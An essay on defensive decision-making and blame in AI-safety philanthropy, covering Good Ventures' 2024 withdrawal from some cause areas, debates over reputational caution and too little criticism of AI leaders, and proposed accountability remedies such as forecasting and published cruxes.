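Estimates of the total cost of defensive medicine differ by a factor of about ten. *C. Y. A.* cites 30% of American health spending, while *Defensive Medicine* (Katz 2019) puts it at about 2.8%. Katz adds that doctors overestimate both their own legal risk and the cost of defensive practice. The low figure fits the military results much better. Most doctors seem to act defensively at times, but this seems to change a fairly small part of what they do. The same could be true of grantmakers, so a funder's admission that it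 worries about its reputation doesn't show how much good work it has refused to fund.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

The best-documented case near AI safety is Good Ventures, the main source of the money that Open Philanthropy directs. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger 2024), published on 14 June 2024, reported that Good Ventures would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not expand into new causes by default. According to one commenter, the areas included wild animals, invertebrates and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Habryka said that his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, could no longer get funding either. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety.

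Part of Moskovitz's explanation in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures* comes close to Artinger's definition of a defensive decision. He preferred to "leave potential value on the table". Of the rationality community, he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do good on average. But unlike Artinger's managers, he is a donor spending his own money, so he was not betraying an employer.

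Moskovitz had been blamed unfairly before. Many people in San Francisco disliked him because they thought he supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for him. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent organisation that would choose its own grants, so that Good Ventures wouldn't have to answer for them. His team told him, correctly in his view, that critics would blame Good Ventures anyway.

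But he also said that "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He had limited energy and attention, and he wasn't convinced that money for insects was better spent than money for chickens or pigs. He had disagreed with how grants turned out too many times to trust the community by default. He had first tried to be more selective, but his impressions when a grant was made didn't predict well enough which grants he would later regret. This is a fairly good argument from results. The individual decisions may all have been reasonable if nobody could pick out the bad grants in advance, but a donor can still learn that a whole category goes wrong more often than he will accept.

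He also did not avoid every risk. He worried about retribution for his national political work but continued it because he believed in it. Berger later attributed the search for other donors to Good Ventures approaching the level of spending its founders had planned. That ordinary financial reason can explain why Good Ventures stopped adding causes, but not why it dropped these ones.

Habryka thinks the effect went much further than the official list. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said that a project had to be *obviously* low-risk to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Habryka had lost funding himself. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response. A commenter on the episode pointed out that Moskovitz had objected to the emphasis on reputation. If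 Habryka is right, most of the damage can't be observed, because it consists of proposals that nobody wrote.

This effect is hard to measure, for example in political advocacy. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker said that other donors had paid for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka thought that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting these groups at all. The shortage of proposals is consistent with both accounts. In another thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone connected with the prediction market Manifold speculated that funders had seen Manifold as a reputational risk. The reply was "This is false", with no explanation.

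There is clearer evidence that criticism made Moskovitz disclose less. He declined to give details of specific decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He said he mainly meant attacks from effective altruists, who were also the people who most wanted to know his reasoning. He described their attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile" and said, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." He later deleted his forum account.

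Other kinds of caution have different causes. Effective Ventures has checked donors more carefully since FTX collapsed because it learned from a real risk, and it kept its investigation private partly for legal reasons. Fairer critics would not change either decision. Geoffrey Irving left industry for a government institute after finding the arguments for doing safety work at AI companies "uneasy to live in day to day", though he thought many of them were correct. That sounds more like conscience than fear of blame. There is little documented evidence that expected blame has kept many people out of AI companies.

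### The case that there was too little blame

Ngo believes the community mostly had the opposite problem. In *What just happened?*, he argues that people were extremely afraid to criticise the powerful in public and too committed to assuming good faith. As a result, the community never openly established who was reasoning in their own interest or lying. He remembers Altman arguing in person that faster progress would make AI safer, and remembers "flinching away" from the possibility that Altman didn't mean it.

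He could find no case of Christiano publicly criticising OpenAI while working there, and says that he and most of his own colleagues did no better. He also argues that if outsiders don't know that a respected researcher would never criticise his employer, they will take his silence for approval.

This argument explains some decisions that fear of blame can't, such as the $30 million grant to OpenAI, the scaling of GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic. The people who made them were not terrified of a visible failure. In the comments, Kulveit suggests why good intentions didn't restrain them. He thinks that money and status gradually change what people believe, until the lucrative choice seems harmless or even helpful, and that intelligent people just find better justifications. If he is right, the prospect of serious criticism would have helped by counteracting the influence of money and status.

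Critics can blame some decision-makers too much and others too little. Funders that publish their reasons get more blame than powerful people who say little. Both problems can also affect the same donor. Moskovitz felt that effective altruists attacked whatever he disclosed, while Habryka guessed that criticising Good Ventures in public made it harder to get its money. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he hadn't intended it.

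Ngo's case is strongest on conduct that people could have criticised at the time, such as Altman's contradictory arguments about computing power. It supports more criticism of that kind, but not condemning people for results they couldn't foresee. Critics would also need some protection, since the people who know most about a laboratory or a funder often depend on it for a salary.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

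Written forecasts have the best support. In a separate part of the tournament, forecasters who answered for their accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.41 for people who got no feedback and answered to nobody. The researchers warned that the two groups weren't well matched, so the true effect may be smaller. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock recommends forecasting tournaments as a possible way to escape blame games, and reports that even very opinionated people become more cautious when they expect others to compare their accuracy with their rivals'. But the tournament lasted only ten months, and nobody has shown that the benefits extend to bets that take a decade to resolve. A funder could still forecast intermediate steps, such as whether a laboratory will keep a written commitment for two years.

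Holding people accountable for both process and accuracy seems a sensible compromise. Members of the group judged on both did about as well individually as those judged on accuracy alone, and their reasoning was almost as persuasive as the process group's. A foundation could do the same by scoring staff on their short-term forecasts and the quality of their written case for each grant, not on whether a single long shot succeeded.

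Hiding the result from reviewers prevents outcome bias, because a result they don't know can't influence them. The experiments with the bypass operation show how large the bias is, but not whether blind reviews would improve an organisation's later decisions. Blind reviews also require someone to prepare the files without hinting at the result. The method would suit small, obscure grants best.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, before they commit to it. None of the accountability experiments above tested pre-mortems. The nearest evidence is that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias after giving reasons for alternative diagnoses, which is a different task. But a pre-mortem takes little effort, and it leaves a record of which dangers people had noticed.

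Ngo proposes that people publish their cruxes, meaning the beliefs that would change their decision if they turned out to be false, and later admit when events have disproved one or say openly that their cruxes have changed. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly said he intended not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's employees and supporters could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. Stating the conditions for leaving a job or a board works in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this practice in AI safety, but it addresses the known problems of sticking with losing investments and of the drift in beliefs that Kulveit describes.

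Agreeing on a review date is the easiest remedy to adopt and also the easiest to ignore, as the missing review of the OpenAI grant shows. Naming an outside reviewer when awarding a grant would make the review harder to skip.
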